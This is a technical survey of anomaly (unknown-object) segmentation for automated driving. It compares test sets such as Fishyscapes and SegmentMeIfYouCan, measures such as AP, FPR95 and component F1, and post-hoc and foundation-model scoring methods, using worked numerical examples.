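# Detecting unknown objects in street scenes with outlier data, adversarial samples, density models and image resynthesis

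## The task, the test images and the measures

Semantic segmentation gives each pixel of an image one label from a fixed list of classes, such as road, car or person. In automated driving, a neural network does this for the frames from the car's camera, and the planning software uses the result as a map of the road and the objects on it. The list has no class for a lost tyre or a deer, but the network still has to label those pixels, so it gives them one of the listed classes. Anomaly segmentation tries to catch these cases by scoring how likely each pixel is to belong to an unknown object.

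Methods for computing such a score vary widely in how much extra training and computation they need. The simplest use the trained network unchanged. Others train it on images of objects from other sources, which stand in for the unknown objects, or generate artificial training samples. Still others fit a probability model to normal street scenes, or redraw the image and look for places where the copy differs from the original. How much the more demanding methods gain depends heavily on the test images and the measure, and both differ more than one would expect from their names.

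### A closed list of classes

Most networks in this field are trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) describe recording it from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, in spring, summer and autumn. They deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images by hand, spending more than an hour and a half on each. Of these images, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing.

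The annotators labelled 30 classes, of which the benchmark scores 19. Six are vehicles (car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle) and two are people (person, and rider for anyone on a bicycle or similar vehicle). The other eleven are road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. Cordts and colleagues excluded eight classes from scoring because they were too rare, including caravan, trailer, bridge and tunnel. The remaining three belong to a group named void, for anything that fits nowhere else. Its "dynamic" part covers movable things such as bins, buggies, luggage, animals and chairs.

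Training and scoring both skip void pixels, so the training images for a Cityscapes network may include dogs and suitcases that were never labelled for it. In this field, an "unknown" object is one that has no class, even if it appears in the training images. Some methods therefore use void pixels as ready-made examples of unknown objects.

For each pixel the network computes 19 raw scores, the logits $f_1,\dots,f_{19}$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

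$$p_c=\frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_{c'=1}^{19}e^{f_{c'}}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the 19 classes whatever is in the picture, and they depend only on the gaps between the logits. If the logit for person exceeds each of the other 18 by 5, person gets a probability of 89%, whether the logits are all high or all low. One class can therefore get a high probability even when every class is a weak match.

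Training does not correct this, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, penalises a low probability for the right class on each labelled pixel and has no term for pixels where no class is right. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) cite a theoretical result by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf that networks built from ReLU units, the most common building block, give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) put a tiger into a driving scene, and a segmentation network that was state of the art at the time labelled it "person" with high confidence.

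Some unknown objects get less confident labels than the tiger did. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) note in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that classifiers tend to be more confident on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. The scores that take little compute rely on this tendency, which does not hold for the tiger.

### Unknown, shifted or misread

An anomaly segmentation method is a function $s$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a map $s(x)$ with a real-valued score for each pixel. To get a yes-or-no decision, a user picks a threshold $\delta$ and flags every pixel whose score exceeds it.

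Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data, so a car in a new colour is not an anomaly. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) instead uses "anomaly" only for rare instances within a known class, such as an odd type of vehicle, and calls objects from unknown categories out-of-distribution (OOD). In this report, both terms refer to objects from unknown classes.

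Domain shift can also raise a score. This is a change in camera, country, weather or light that alters normal scenes without adding any unknown class. A gravel road in Switzerland belongs to the road class but looks little like the asphalt in Cityscapes, and Chan and colleagues warn that cracks, leaves and wet or gravelly surfaces may trigger false alarms. Ordinary misclassification can raise the score too, when an object belongs to a known class but the network picks a different one, such as truck for bus. Uncertainty is also high along the outlines of ordinary objects, where one known class meets another, and Hendrycks and colleagues saw high anomaly scores there. A single number per pixel does not show which of these causes raised it, so a good test set needs enough shifted and ambiguous normal pixels to expose a method that confuses them with unknown objects.

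The definition is also unclear in borderline cases. A rickshaw, for example, could count as an unknown object or an unusual car. Chan and colleagues address this with a second task, obstacle segmentation, which covers anything on the road that a car cannot drive over, known or unknown.

### Real objects on the road: LostAndFound

*Lost and Found* (2016), the oldest of the common test sets, introduced 112 stereo video sequences from 13 street scenarios, with 37 types of obstacle on the road, many of them small. The recordings come from the Stuttgart area and use the same camera setup as Cityscapes, so there is little domain shift for a network trained on Cityscapes. Annotators outlined the obstacles finely and the free road surface coarsely, and left the rest of the image unlabeled.

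The dataset has three weaknesses for this purpose. The first is that its training and test parts overlap. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street datasets, reports that 26 of the 37 obstacle types appear in both. Hendrycks and colleagues count 35 objects and find that only nine are new at test time. A method trained on the first part has therefore already seen most of the obstacle types in the second, an advantage that a method trained only on Cityscapes does not have.

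The labels are also a problem because they mark children and bicycles as hazards, although both are Cityscapes classes. A segmentation network would lose points for correctly recognising a child. Chan and colleagues removed the images with such objects, along with invalid annotations, and named the remainder LostAndFound-NoKnown. This reduced the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043 and from 1,864 separate obstacle regions to 1,709.

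The filtered dataset still lacks variety. Chan and colleagues count only seven kinds of object in it, and many images are neighbouring frames from the same video that show the same box at nearly the same distance. A thousand such images provide much less independent evidence than a thousand unrelated ones would.

### Pasted objects and relabelled ones: Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues built Fishyscapes from existing images. For the part named Static, they pasted objects from Pascal VOC, a general-purpose image collection, into Cityscapes validation images. The objects come from twelve classes that Cityscapes lacks: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and television. Their size and position are random, but animals are more likely to appear in the lower half of the picture and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. They adjusted the pasted objects to match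 the look of Cityscapes images and added synthetic fog to some backgrounds, to prevent cheating by comparing a test image with the known original. Background pixels from the void group do not count, since they may be borderline unknown. Thirty validation images are public, and 1,000 test images are hidden.

A companion set, Fishyscapes Web, works the same way but uses new objects collected from the internet every three months. The data are kept secret and renewed because, if the normal images and the outliers were both public, a classifier could learn to separate just those two groups. It would then score as well as a detector that separates normal images from everything else, although only the detector would help on a real road.

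Fishyscapes Lost and Found uses real objects. Blum and colleagues built it from LostAndFound by dropping the sequences with children and bicycles and thinning out repetitive frames, which left 100 validation and 275 test images. They also labelled the whole of each image, so pixels on buildings and parked cars now count as normal and can produce false alarms.

Hendrycks and colleagues object that pasted objects are lit from the wrong side, have the wrong orientation and have detectable edges. They argue that software for detecting manipulated photographs could find these objects without any information about what belongs on a street. Blum and colleagues did leave out the blending steps that need a 3D model, such as adapting shadows. They use the real-object set to expose methods that detect little besides pasting.

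Shoeb and colleagues also note that pasting closely resembles outlier exposure, where a detector trains on objects from another dataset, often pasted into street scenes. This point matters more for comparing families of methods, because a detector trained with outlier exposure has often seen images similar to those in Static. Its results on Static therefore deserve less weight than its results on real objects.

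### Simulated objects and held-out classes: StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly

Hendrycks and colleagues offered two alternatives, which together form the CAOS benchmark. StreetHazards comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Because the simulator renders the unknown object together with the street, the object's lighting and perspective match the scene. Three simulated towns supply 5,125 training images with 12 classes, a fourth supplies 1,031 validation images, and two more supply 1,500 test images that contain 250 different foreign 3D models, including kangaroos, bathtubs, pirate ships and zeppelins. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the objects' size and location may be unrealistic. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) observes that the towns differ only slightly and follow one theme, so the backgrounds vary less than the objects.

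BDD-Anomaly consists of photographs from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and treats three of that dataset's 18 classes (motorcycle, train and bicycle) as unknown. It has 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing, with every image that contains an unknown class placed in the test set. The unknown objects were in the original scenes rather than pasted in, and the weather varies. However, the benchmark largely tests whether a method detects bicycles, because BDD100K has 10,229 annotated bicycles, compared with 4,296 motorcycles and 180 trains.

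It also requires a network trained on exactly this reduced data, because any network trained on the full Cityscapes data has learned all three classes. Chan and colleagues ran no experiments on it for that reason, and because they found ordinary objects mislabelled as trains and bicycles.

### Web photographs and a road-only test: SegmentMeIfYouCan

SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark of Chan and colleagues, has two tracks, each with its own images. RoadAnomaly21 consists of 100 photographs from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 types of unknown object, mainly animals and unfamiliar vehicles. The objects can appear anywhere in the image and range in size from 122 to 883,319 pixels, which is more than a third of the image. Anything that fits a Cityscapes class counts as normal. Mountains, water and street lights count as void, as do cases that are ambiguous because the scene looks too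 different from Cityscapes. Shoeb and colleagues left out RoadAnomaly, the older set that RoadAnomaly21 extends, because its cameras were not at the height and angle of a car's camera. That objection probably applies in part to RoadAnomaly21 as well.

RoadObstacle21 is closer to what a car would meet. Its 327 images, taken in Switzerland and Germany, show 31 types of object placed on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Of these images, 105 come from *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), a paper on one of the redrawing methods. The road surfaces include cracked and wet asphalt, gravel and brick, so the set combines unknown objects with a marked domain shift. Chan and colleagues excluded another 85 images of night scenes and snowstorms from their experiments because the shift was too large.

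RoadObstacle21 scores methods only on the road and labels every pixel outside it void. False alarms on shop windows or treetops therefore lower a method's score in RoadAnomaly21 but not in RoadObstacle21. Applying the same restriction in a car would also require knowing where the road is, and an obstacle can make that harder to determine.

The organisers withhold the test labels for both tracks and compute the scores on their own server. They publish 10 labelled validation images for the first track and 30 for the second, so entrants can check that their software runs.

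The table below compares the test sets. The last column gives unknown pixels as a share of all scored pixels, excluding void pixels. It is calculated from the pixel counts that Blum and colleagues give for Static and the shares that Chan and colleagues list for the other sets.

| Test set | Test images | Unknown objects | Share of scored pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | 7 kinds, real | 0.8% |
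| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | 12 classes, pasted | 2.4% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | real, relabelled | 0.3% (validation part) |
| StreetHazards | 1,500 | 250 models, simulated | – |
| BDD-Anomaly | 810 | 3 held-out classes, real | 1.0% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 26 kinds, real | 14.4% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 31 kinds, real | 0.3% |

### Measures that count pixels

Let $Y_1$ be the set of pixels that truly belong to unknown objects, $Y_0$ the set of normal pixels, and $\hat Y_1(\delta)$ the set of scored pixels that a method flags at threshold $\delta$. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that deserve it, and recall is the share of unknown-object pixels that the method finds:

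$$\text{precision}(\delta)=\frac{|\hat Y_1(\delta)\cap Y_1|}{|\hat Y_1(\delta)|},\qquad \text{recall}(\delta)=\frac{|\hat Y_1(\delta)\cap Y_1|}{|Y_1|}$$

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP), which many papers write as AuPRC, is the area under the curve that this trade-off traces:

$$\text{AP}=\int \text{precision}(\delta)\;d\,\text{recall}(\delta)$$

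A perfect detector has an AP of 100%. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AP equal, on average, to the share of unknown pixels in the data (last column of the table). An AP of 15% is roughly chance on RoadAnomaly21 but about fifty times chance on RoadObstacle21, so AP values are not comparable across the two.

FPR95 looks at one demanding point on the scale. It sets the threshold $\delta'$ at which the method finds 95% of the unknown-object pixels, and asks what share of the normal pixels the method flags along with them:

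$$\text{FPR}_{95}=\frac{|\hat Y_1(\delta')\cap Y_0|}{|Y_0|}\quad\text{where}\quad \text{recall}(\delta')=0.95$$

Lower is better. An FPR95 of 5% may sound respectable, and RoadObstacle21 shows why it is not. Obstacles cover 0.12% of all image pixels there and normal road covers 39.08%. Out of 100,000 pixels, then, 120 are obstacle and 39,080 are normal road. At 95% recall the method finds 114 of the 120. At a false positive rate of 5% it also flags 1,954 pixels of empty road, and precision comes to

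$$\frac{114}{114+1954}\approx 5.5\%.$$

About 17 of every 18 flagged pixels are false. At a rate of 0.1%, the method flags 39 road pixels by mistake, and precision rises to $114/(114+39)\approx 74\%$. For half of the flagged pixels to be correct, the rate must stay below about 0.3%. In a full frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the resolution of RoadObstacle21, a 5% rate means some 40,000 wrongly flagged pixels, compared with an average of 2,500 obstacle pixels. Small differences in FPR95 between methods can therefore determine whether a detector is usable.

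Blum and colleagues reject the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure, because of the same imbalance. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and a reduction in that rate from 5% to 0.1% covers only about a twentieth of its axis. Hendrycks and colleagues still report the ROC area, alongside AP and FPR95.

Published values cannot all be compared in one table, because papers compute the measures differently. Shoeb and colleagues pool all pixels of the test set and compute each measure once. Hendrycks and colleagues compute each measure on each image separately and average the results, because the pixels of all images would not fit into memory together. For FPR95, this gives every image its own threshold, chosen with knowledge of where the object is. Pooling uses one threshold for all images, which is closer to the situation in a car.

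### Measures that count objects

Pixel measures favour large objects. The largest object in RoadAnomaly21 has 7,240 times as many pixels as the smallest, so a method could miss many small objects while barely lowering its AP. Pixel counts also don't distinguish between 40,000 false-positive pixels in one patch of shadow and the same number spread over a thousand specks, each of which might make a car brake.

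Component F1 counts connected regions of pixels instead. It needs a yes-or-no mask. By default, SegmentMeIfYouCan makes one by choosing the threshold that works best on the test labels, then deletes flagged regions smaller than 500 pixels for RoadAnomaly21 or 50 pixels for RoadObstacle21.

For a true region $k$, let $U$ be the union of all flagged regions that touch it, and $O$ the pixels of all other true regions. Chan and colleagues measure how well the flags cover $k$ with an adjusted overlap:

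$$\text{sIoU}(k)=\frac{|U\cap k|}{|k\cup(U\setminus O)|}$$

Suppose two boxes of 100 pixels each lie side by side, and the method flags both in one blob of 250 pixels, 50 of which are road. Plain overlap for either box is 100/250, or 0.40, because the other box counts as an error. The adjusted version leaves the other box out of the denominator and gives 100/150, or 0.67. Chan and colleagues justify the change by arguing that, for driving, knowing which areas are blocked matters more than counting the obstacles.

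A flagged region $\hat k$ gets its own mark, the share of its pixels that lie on some true region:

$$\text{PPV}(\hat k)=\frac{|\hat k\cap K(\hat k)|}{|\hat k|}$$

where $K(\hat k)$ is the union of the true regions it touches. For the blob this is 200/250, or 0.80. Given a required overlap $\tau$, a true region counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds $\tau$ and as missed (FN) otherwise, and a flagged region counts as a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is at most $\tau$. Then

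$$F_1(\tau)=\frac{2\,\text{TP}(\tau)}{2\,\text{TP}(\tau)+\text{FN}(\tau)+\text{FP}(\tau)}$$

and component F1 is the average over the eleven values $\tau=0.25,0.30,\dots,0.75$. In the example both boxes count as found up to $\tau=0.65$ and as missed from 0.70 on, and the blob is never a false alarm. A method with a good AP can still do badly here if it covers objects only in part or scatters small false regions over the road.

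One more measure keeps watch on the original task. For each known class, intersection over union compares the predicted area with the true one:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}$$

This time the letters stand for pixels of that class, counted over the whole test set, excluding void pixels. mIoU is the mean IoU over the 19 classes. If a method detects lost tyres but lowers mIoU, the car's segmentation of pedestrians and kerbs is less accurate on every drive, including the great majority when there is no tyre on the road.

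### What methods add to a trained network

Some methods compute an anomaly score from a trained network without changing the network. Others, according to Chan and colleagues, tune the network to detect anomalies by using additional data or modifying the architecture.

Additional data usually means proxy outliers, objects that stand in for the unknown ones. They may be void pixels from Cityscapes or objects from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Other methods generate their outliers. All of these approaches rely on the assumption that future unknown objects on the road will resemble the proxies in the features the network detects. The argument about A and B applies fully here, and a benchmark with seven kinds of object is a weak test of that assumption.

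Changes to the model range in size from one extra output for "none of these" to a density model on top of the network's features or a second network that redraws the scene. They rely on the added part responding more strongly to an unknown object than to a gravel road or an unfamiliar façade. Each addition may also increase computing time or lower mIoU.

Many methods combine these approaches. SynBoost, for instance, compares the image with a redrawn copy, and Chan and colleagues also list it as needing outlier data. Their result tables have a separate column for this requirement, but entrants can choose the underlying network. In the first round of results, some methods used a network with 90.3% mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images and others used one with 80.3%, so a gap between two entries may come from the network as well as the method.

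## Scores read from an already trained network

A post-hoc score is an anomaly score computed from a trained network's logits, without retraining the network or using outlier data. It adds very little computation, so a method that needs more is worth building only if it detects anomalies better.

### Four scores from the same logits

The oldest of these scores uses the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it for image classifiers. Softmax entropy takes in the whole distribution. It is zero if one class has all the probability and reaches $\log 19\approx 2.94$ if all classes are equally likely. The maximum logit, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced StreetHazards, leaves out the softmax. Energy leaves it out too, but adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm of the sum. With signs chosen so that a higher value means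 a more suspicious pixel, the four scores are

$$s_{\text{MSP}}=1-\max_c p_c,\qquad s_{\text{ent}}=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$
$$s_{\text{ML}}=-\max_c f_c,\qquad s_{\text{E}}=-\log\sum_c e^{f_c}.$$

The first of three example pixels is on a clear stretch of road, where the logit for road is 12 and the other 18 logits are 4. The second is on a kerb, where road and sidewalk both have a logit of 5 and the other 17 classes have 1. The third has the first pixel's logits with 8 subtracted from each, so road has 4 and the rest have −4.

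| Score | Clear road | Kerb | Clear road, all logits 8 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.006 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
| Entropy | 0.054 | 1.377 | 0.054 |
| Maximum logit | −12.00 | −5.00 | −4.00 |
| Energy | −12.01 | −5.84 | −4.01 |

All four scores are higher for the ambiguous kerb than for the clear road. For the third pixel, the two softmax scores are the same as for the clear road, while the maximum logit and energy are the highest of the three. The definition of softmax explains the difference:

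$$\log\max_c p_c=\max_c f_c-\log\sum_c e^{f_c}$$

Subtracting 8 from every logit lowers both terms on the right by 8, so the top probability stays the same. The two logit scores retain this shift, which softmax removes.

The size of the logits is not necessarily a reliable sign of unknown objects, because adding a constant to all the logits of a pixel leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not directly require large logits on normal pixels. Shoeb and colleagues describe a theoretical motivation for energy. If $e^{f_c}$ is treated as an unnormalised joint probability of the input and class $c$, summing over the classes gives an unnormalised probability of the input, and energy is its negative logarithm. But ordinary training fits only the probability of each class given the input, so the case for both logit scores is mainly empirical. The two scores also tend to agree.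 With 19 classes, the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum logit by at most 2.94, and it comes near that only when many classes have similar logits.

*Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared three of the scores on one network, a DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet101 backbone and 80.3% mIoU on Cityscapes. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, maximum softmax reached an AP of 6.0%, entropy 13.9% and maximum logit 18.8%. The order was the same on Fishyscapes Static and on the 60 images of RoadAnomaly. This order does not hold for every measure. With a ResNet50 backbone, maximum logit had a worse FPR95 than maximum softmax, 49.0% against 45.0%.

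Shoeb and colleagues tested maximum logit and entropy on a network built on DINOv2, a large backbone pretrained without labels. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, maximum logit had an AP of 60.2% and entropy 36.9%. On RoadObstacle21, they report an AP of 42.73% for both. Two different scores rarely have the same AP to the second decimal, so one of the two numbers may be a copying error.

Jung and colleagues also measured how much the false alarms would degrade the segmentation map sent to the planning software. They set each score's threshold to catch 95% of the unknown-object pixels in Fishyscapes Lost and Found, then marked every Cityscapes validation pixel above it as unknown. mIoU fell from 80.3% to 19.2% with maximum softmax and to 26.2% with maximum logit, too low for either segmentation to be usable.

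### Class boundaries, rare classes and standardized max logits

Many of these false alarms lie along the outlines of ordinary objects, where neither neighbouring class gets a very high logit, as in the kerb example.

Rare classes cause false alarms as well. Jung and colleagues found that the maximum logit has a different range for each predicted class, so an unknown object that the network labels as road can have a higher maximum logit than a real train. Any single threshold that catches the object would then flag the train too.

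Their remedy, standardized max logits (SML), puts the classes on a common scale. They run the network on the training images, collect the maximum logits of all pixels that it assigns to class $c$, and compute their mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. For a test pixel with predicted class $\hat c$, the standardized value is

$$S=\frac{\max_c f_c-\mu_{\hat c}}{\sigma_{\hat c}}$$

and the anomaly score is $-S$. Suppose the maximum logit averages 14 for road and 7 for train, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. A box labelled as road with a maximum logit of 9 looks more normal than a typical train pixel at 7. After standardization, the box has −2.5 and the train has 0, so the box is now the more suspicious of the two.

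Two filters then adjust the scores using neighbouring pixels. Boundary suppression marks pixels within eight pixels of a change in predicted class and replaces their scores with the average score of nearby unmarked pixels. It repeats this four times with a narrower band each time, so that scores from inside objects spread towards the outline. Dilated smoothing then applies a blur whose sample points lie six pixels apart, which removes isolated values that differ sharply from their surroundings.

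On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, standardization alone raised AP from 18.8% to 27.6% and cut FPR95 from 38.1% to 15.5%. Adding boundary suppression brought these figures to 31.6% and 14.6%, and adding smoothing brought them to 36.6% and 14.5%. Most of the reduction in false alarms therefore comes from rescaling the classes, while the filters mainly improve AP. Without rescaling, applying the filters to raw maximum logits lowered AP by 1.5 points and raised FPR95 by 2.6 points. Jung and colleagues attribute this to averaging values that mean different things in different classes. In the Cityscapes test described above, the full method kept an mIoU of 68.7%.

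The network takes 61 milliseconds, standardization adds about 1, and the filters add another 14. The authors concede that smoothing could erase obstacles no larger than noise, which is a drawback for a method meant to find small objects on the road.

Domain shift may be a bigger problem. On RoadAnomaly, SML improved AP by only 1.4 points over the maximum logit. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, list an FPR95 of 91.3% for SML on the validation images of RoadObstacle21, compared with 3.8% for maximum softmax. That set has only 30 images, and the two results may come from different networks. Still, such a failure would be unsurprising, because SML takes its means and standard deviations from Cityscapes, and a gravel road may have much lower logits than Cityscapes asphalt.

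### Repeated passes: Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

Entropy has a further weakness. It is high for an unfamiliar object, but also for a familiar scene that is hard to read. Repeated predictions can separate the two. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network several times with a random part of its units switched off, and an ensemble runs several separately trained networks. Shoeb and colleagues give the decomposition

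$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\overline{H[p]}}_{\text{average ambiguity}}$$

where $H[\bar p]$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction and $\overline{H[p]}$ is the average entropy of the single predictions. If two passes both give road and sidewalk 50% each, the total is 0.69 and disagreement is zero. If one pass gives road 100% and the other gives sidewalk 100%, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is disagreement. Only the second case suggests that the network lacks knowledge.

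Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles have not produced good results on the street benchmarks. On RoadObstacle21, Shoeb and colleagues list an AP of 4.9% for Monte Carlo dropout and 1.1% for an ensemble, compared with 15.7% for maximum softmax. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, dropout is slightly ahead of maximum softmax (36.8% against 30.1%), but the ensemble reaches only 2.9%. The underlying networks may differ, so we can't judge the idea from these numbers alone. But every extra pass takes about as much computation as the first, and an ensemble also requires training several networks, so repeated-pass methods need stronger evidence to justify using them.

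Gradients from a single network can also provide a score. Pixel-wise gradient norms (PGN) measure how strongly the loss at a pixel would change the network, assuming that an object outside all classes produces large gradients. In the same survey, PGN reaches 69.3% on LostAndFound-NoKnown but only 16.5% on RoadObstacle21, where the roads look less like Cityscapes. ODIN is closer to the adversarial methods because it adds a small adversarial change to the input image before computing the softmax.

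### Mask2Former and the score "rejected by all"

The networks above classify each pixel separately. Mask2Former, a segmentation network by Cheng and colleagues, proposes regions and classifies each region as a whole. It has a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, often 100. For a given image, query $n$ produces a mask $M_n$, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and a probability distribution $P_n$ over the known classes and one extra class for "void". During training, a matching step pairs each true region with the query that fits it best, and the loss pushes that query towards the region's mask and class. The score of class $k$ at pixel $x$ is a sum over all queries:

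$$L_k(x)=\sum_{n}P_n(k)\,M_n(x)$$

The network does not apply a softmax across the 19 class scores of a pixel, so all of them can stay close to zero if no mask with a known class covers the pixel. In an ordinary segmentation network, the class probabilities of a pixel cannot all be close to zero.

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that most queries specialise in one class during training. They removed all queries except the specialist for a given class and measured how well it still segmented that class on Cityscapes. Most classes were hardly affected, and only rare ones such as train, truck and bus got worse. The network thus behaves roughly like 19 separate yes-or-no classifiers, and a pixel for which all of them are low probably belongs to something else. The score, "rejected by all" (RbA), is

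$$\text{RbA}(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{19}\tanh\big(L_k(x)\big)$$

If one class has a score of 0.95 and the others have zero, RbA is about −0.74. If three classes have 0.05 each, it is about −0.15, which is much more suspicious. The sum also helps at boundaries. A pixel between road and sidewalk with 0.5 for each gets −0.92, lower than the confident pixel's −0.74. The maximum logit would mark the boundary pixel as more suspicious, giving it −0.5 and the confident pixel −0.95.

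Without any outlier data, RbA reached an AP of 86.1% and an FPR95 of 15.9% on RoadAnomaly21, and an AP of 87.8% and an FPR95 of 3.3% on RoadObstacle21. These are large improvements over the earlier scores, but at an FPR95 of 3.3%, only about 8% of the pixels flagged on RoadObstacle21 belong to an obstacle.

To help judge how much of this is due to the formula, the table combines results from Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues and from Jung and colleagues on the same validation images. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

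| Score | Network and backbone | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 | 18.8 / 38.1 | 24.4 / 64.9 |
| SML | DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 | 36.6 / 14.5 | 25.8 / 49.7 |
| RbA | Mask2Former, ResNet101 | 30.1 / 26.3 | 38.1 / 82.7 |
| Maximum logit | Mask2Former, Swin-B | 58.5 / 22.1 | 77.3 / 16.9 |
| RbA | Mask2Former, Swin-B | 61.0 / 10.6 | 78.5 / 11.8 |

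On the same Mask2Former with Swin-B, a large transformer backbone, the plain maximum logit comes within three points of RbA in AP. RbA's formula mostly reduces false alarms. Nearly all of the jump in AP on RoadAnomaly, from 24.4% to 77.3%, comes with the change of network, and much of it depends on the backbone. With ResNet101, RbA loses half of its AP on both datasets and falls behind SML on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. With WideResNet38, another convolutional backbone, it drops to 21.6% on RoadAnomaly. Because the two papers trained their networks differently, only large gaps between their results, such as these, are informative.

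RbA is also slightly less convenient than its formula suggests, because Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues trained their own Mask2Former for it, with one decoder layer instead of the usual nine.

### Maskomaly and its ten labelled images

Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023), in *Maskomaly*, do use an off-the-shelf Mask2Former, with the larger Swin-L backbone. They combine two maps:

$$o_{\text{rej}}(x)=\min_{n\in\mathcal I}\Big(1-M_n(x)\max_k P_n(k)\Big),\qquad o_{\text{acc}}(x)=\max_{n\in\mathcal A}M_n(x)\,P_n(\text{void})$$

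The first map, $o_{\text{rej}}$, is computed from $\mathcal I$, the queries assigned to known classes, and is high where none of them covers the pixel with confidence. A boundary rule sets it close to zero where two known regions overlap. The second map, $o_{\text{acc}}$, is computed from $\mathcal A$, a few queries whose masks tend to fall on unknown objects. A standard Mask2Former discards those masks. The final score is $0.6\,o_{\text{rej}}+0.4\,o_{\text{acc}}$.

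On RoadAnomaly21 it achieves an AP of 93.4% and an FPR95 of 6.9%, better than RbA without outlier data. Ackermann and Sakaridis call the method zero-shot, meaning that it isn't trained on anomalies. However, they chose the queries in $\mathcal A$ by checking which masks overlapped the labelled anomalies in the benchmark's ten validation images. They used the same images to find queries associated with ambiguous ground, which they add to $\mathcal I$. The first map and the boundary rule, which don't use these labels, reach an AP of only 58.4% on their own. The other 35 points come from steps that rely on the ten labelled images, which are a very small amount of outlier data from the same benchmark.

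The choice also transfers poorly to small obstacles. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that over half of the unknown-object pixels in Fishyscapes Lost and Found fall inside the mask of a known class. When Yan and Elger reran Maskomaly on that dataset, its AP was 17.2%, lower than that of the maximum logit score from an ordinary DeepLabv3+.

RbA and Maskomaly both need a network that predicts masks and a class for each mask. Shoeb and colleagues see this as a main drawback because a carmaker with a different network would have to replace it. They also consider Swin-L, with about 200 million parameters, impractical for real-time use in a vehicle.

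### Training-free detectors built on foundation models

Since 2025, several groups have used foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images or text for many purposes. These groups do not train their detectors on outliers, but the detectors differ considerably in other ways.

Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025) present the simplest method in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*. They take an InternImage backbone with a decoder already fine-tuned on Cityscapes and sort the features of each image into five clusters. If more than 30% of the pixels in a cluster have a maximum logit below 1.5, the whole cluster counts as unknown. With a backbone of 256 million parameters, this gives an AP of 50.0% on RoadAnomaly, but an FPR95 of 61.6%. They suspect that known and unknown objects often share clusters in complex scenes. They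 also concede that the results are not near the state of the art, so a powerful backbone is evidently not enough by itself.

In *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025) use CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space. They fine-tune it on Cityscapes and compare the features at each pixel with the names of the 19 classes. They turn the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, compute the entropy and rescale it within the image. An algorithm called graph cut then separates a coherent uncertain region from the rest, starting from the most uncertain tenth of the pixels and the least uncertain tenth. Because these shares are fixed, the algorithm starts from "uncertain" pixels even in an image with no unknown object.

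Clipomaly can correct this in a later step. An image-tagging model suggests names for what is in the picture, Clipomaly adds the names that fit the uncertain region to the list of classes, and the network segments the image again. A pixel counts as unknown if it gets one of the added names. Clipomaly reaches an AP of 84.7% and an FPR95 of 14.9% on RoadAnomaly, compared with 76.5% and 27.4% when a fixed dictionary replaces the tagging model. Reichard and colleagues warn that the tagging model may be too computationally demanding for a car.

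Yan and Elger extend Maskomaly with a check for gaps in the road. One of the Mask2Former queries consistently covers the road, so they draw a filled polygon around its mask and look for areas inside it that the mask leaves out. CLIP compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 classes. If none fits with a confidence above 0.8, the gap gets a high anomaly score. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, this raises AP from Maskomaly's 17.2% to 67.4%, and to 75.0% when they add descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". On RoadAnomaly, where large objects dominate, the gain is only about two points. The method still uses Maskomaly's hand-picked queries, so it still depends on ten labelled images.

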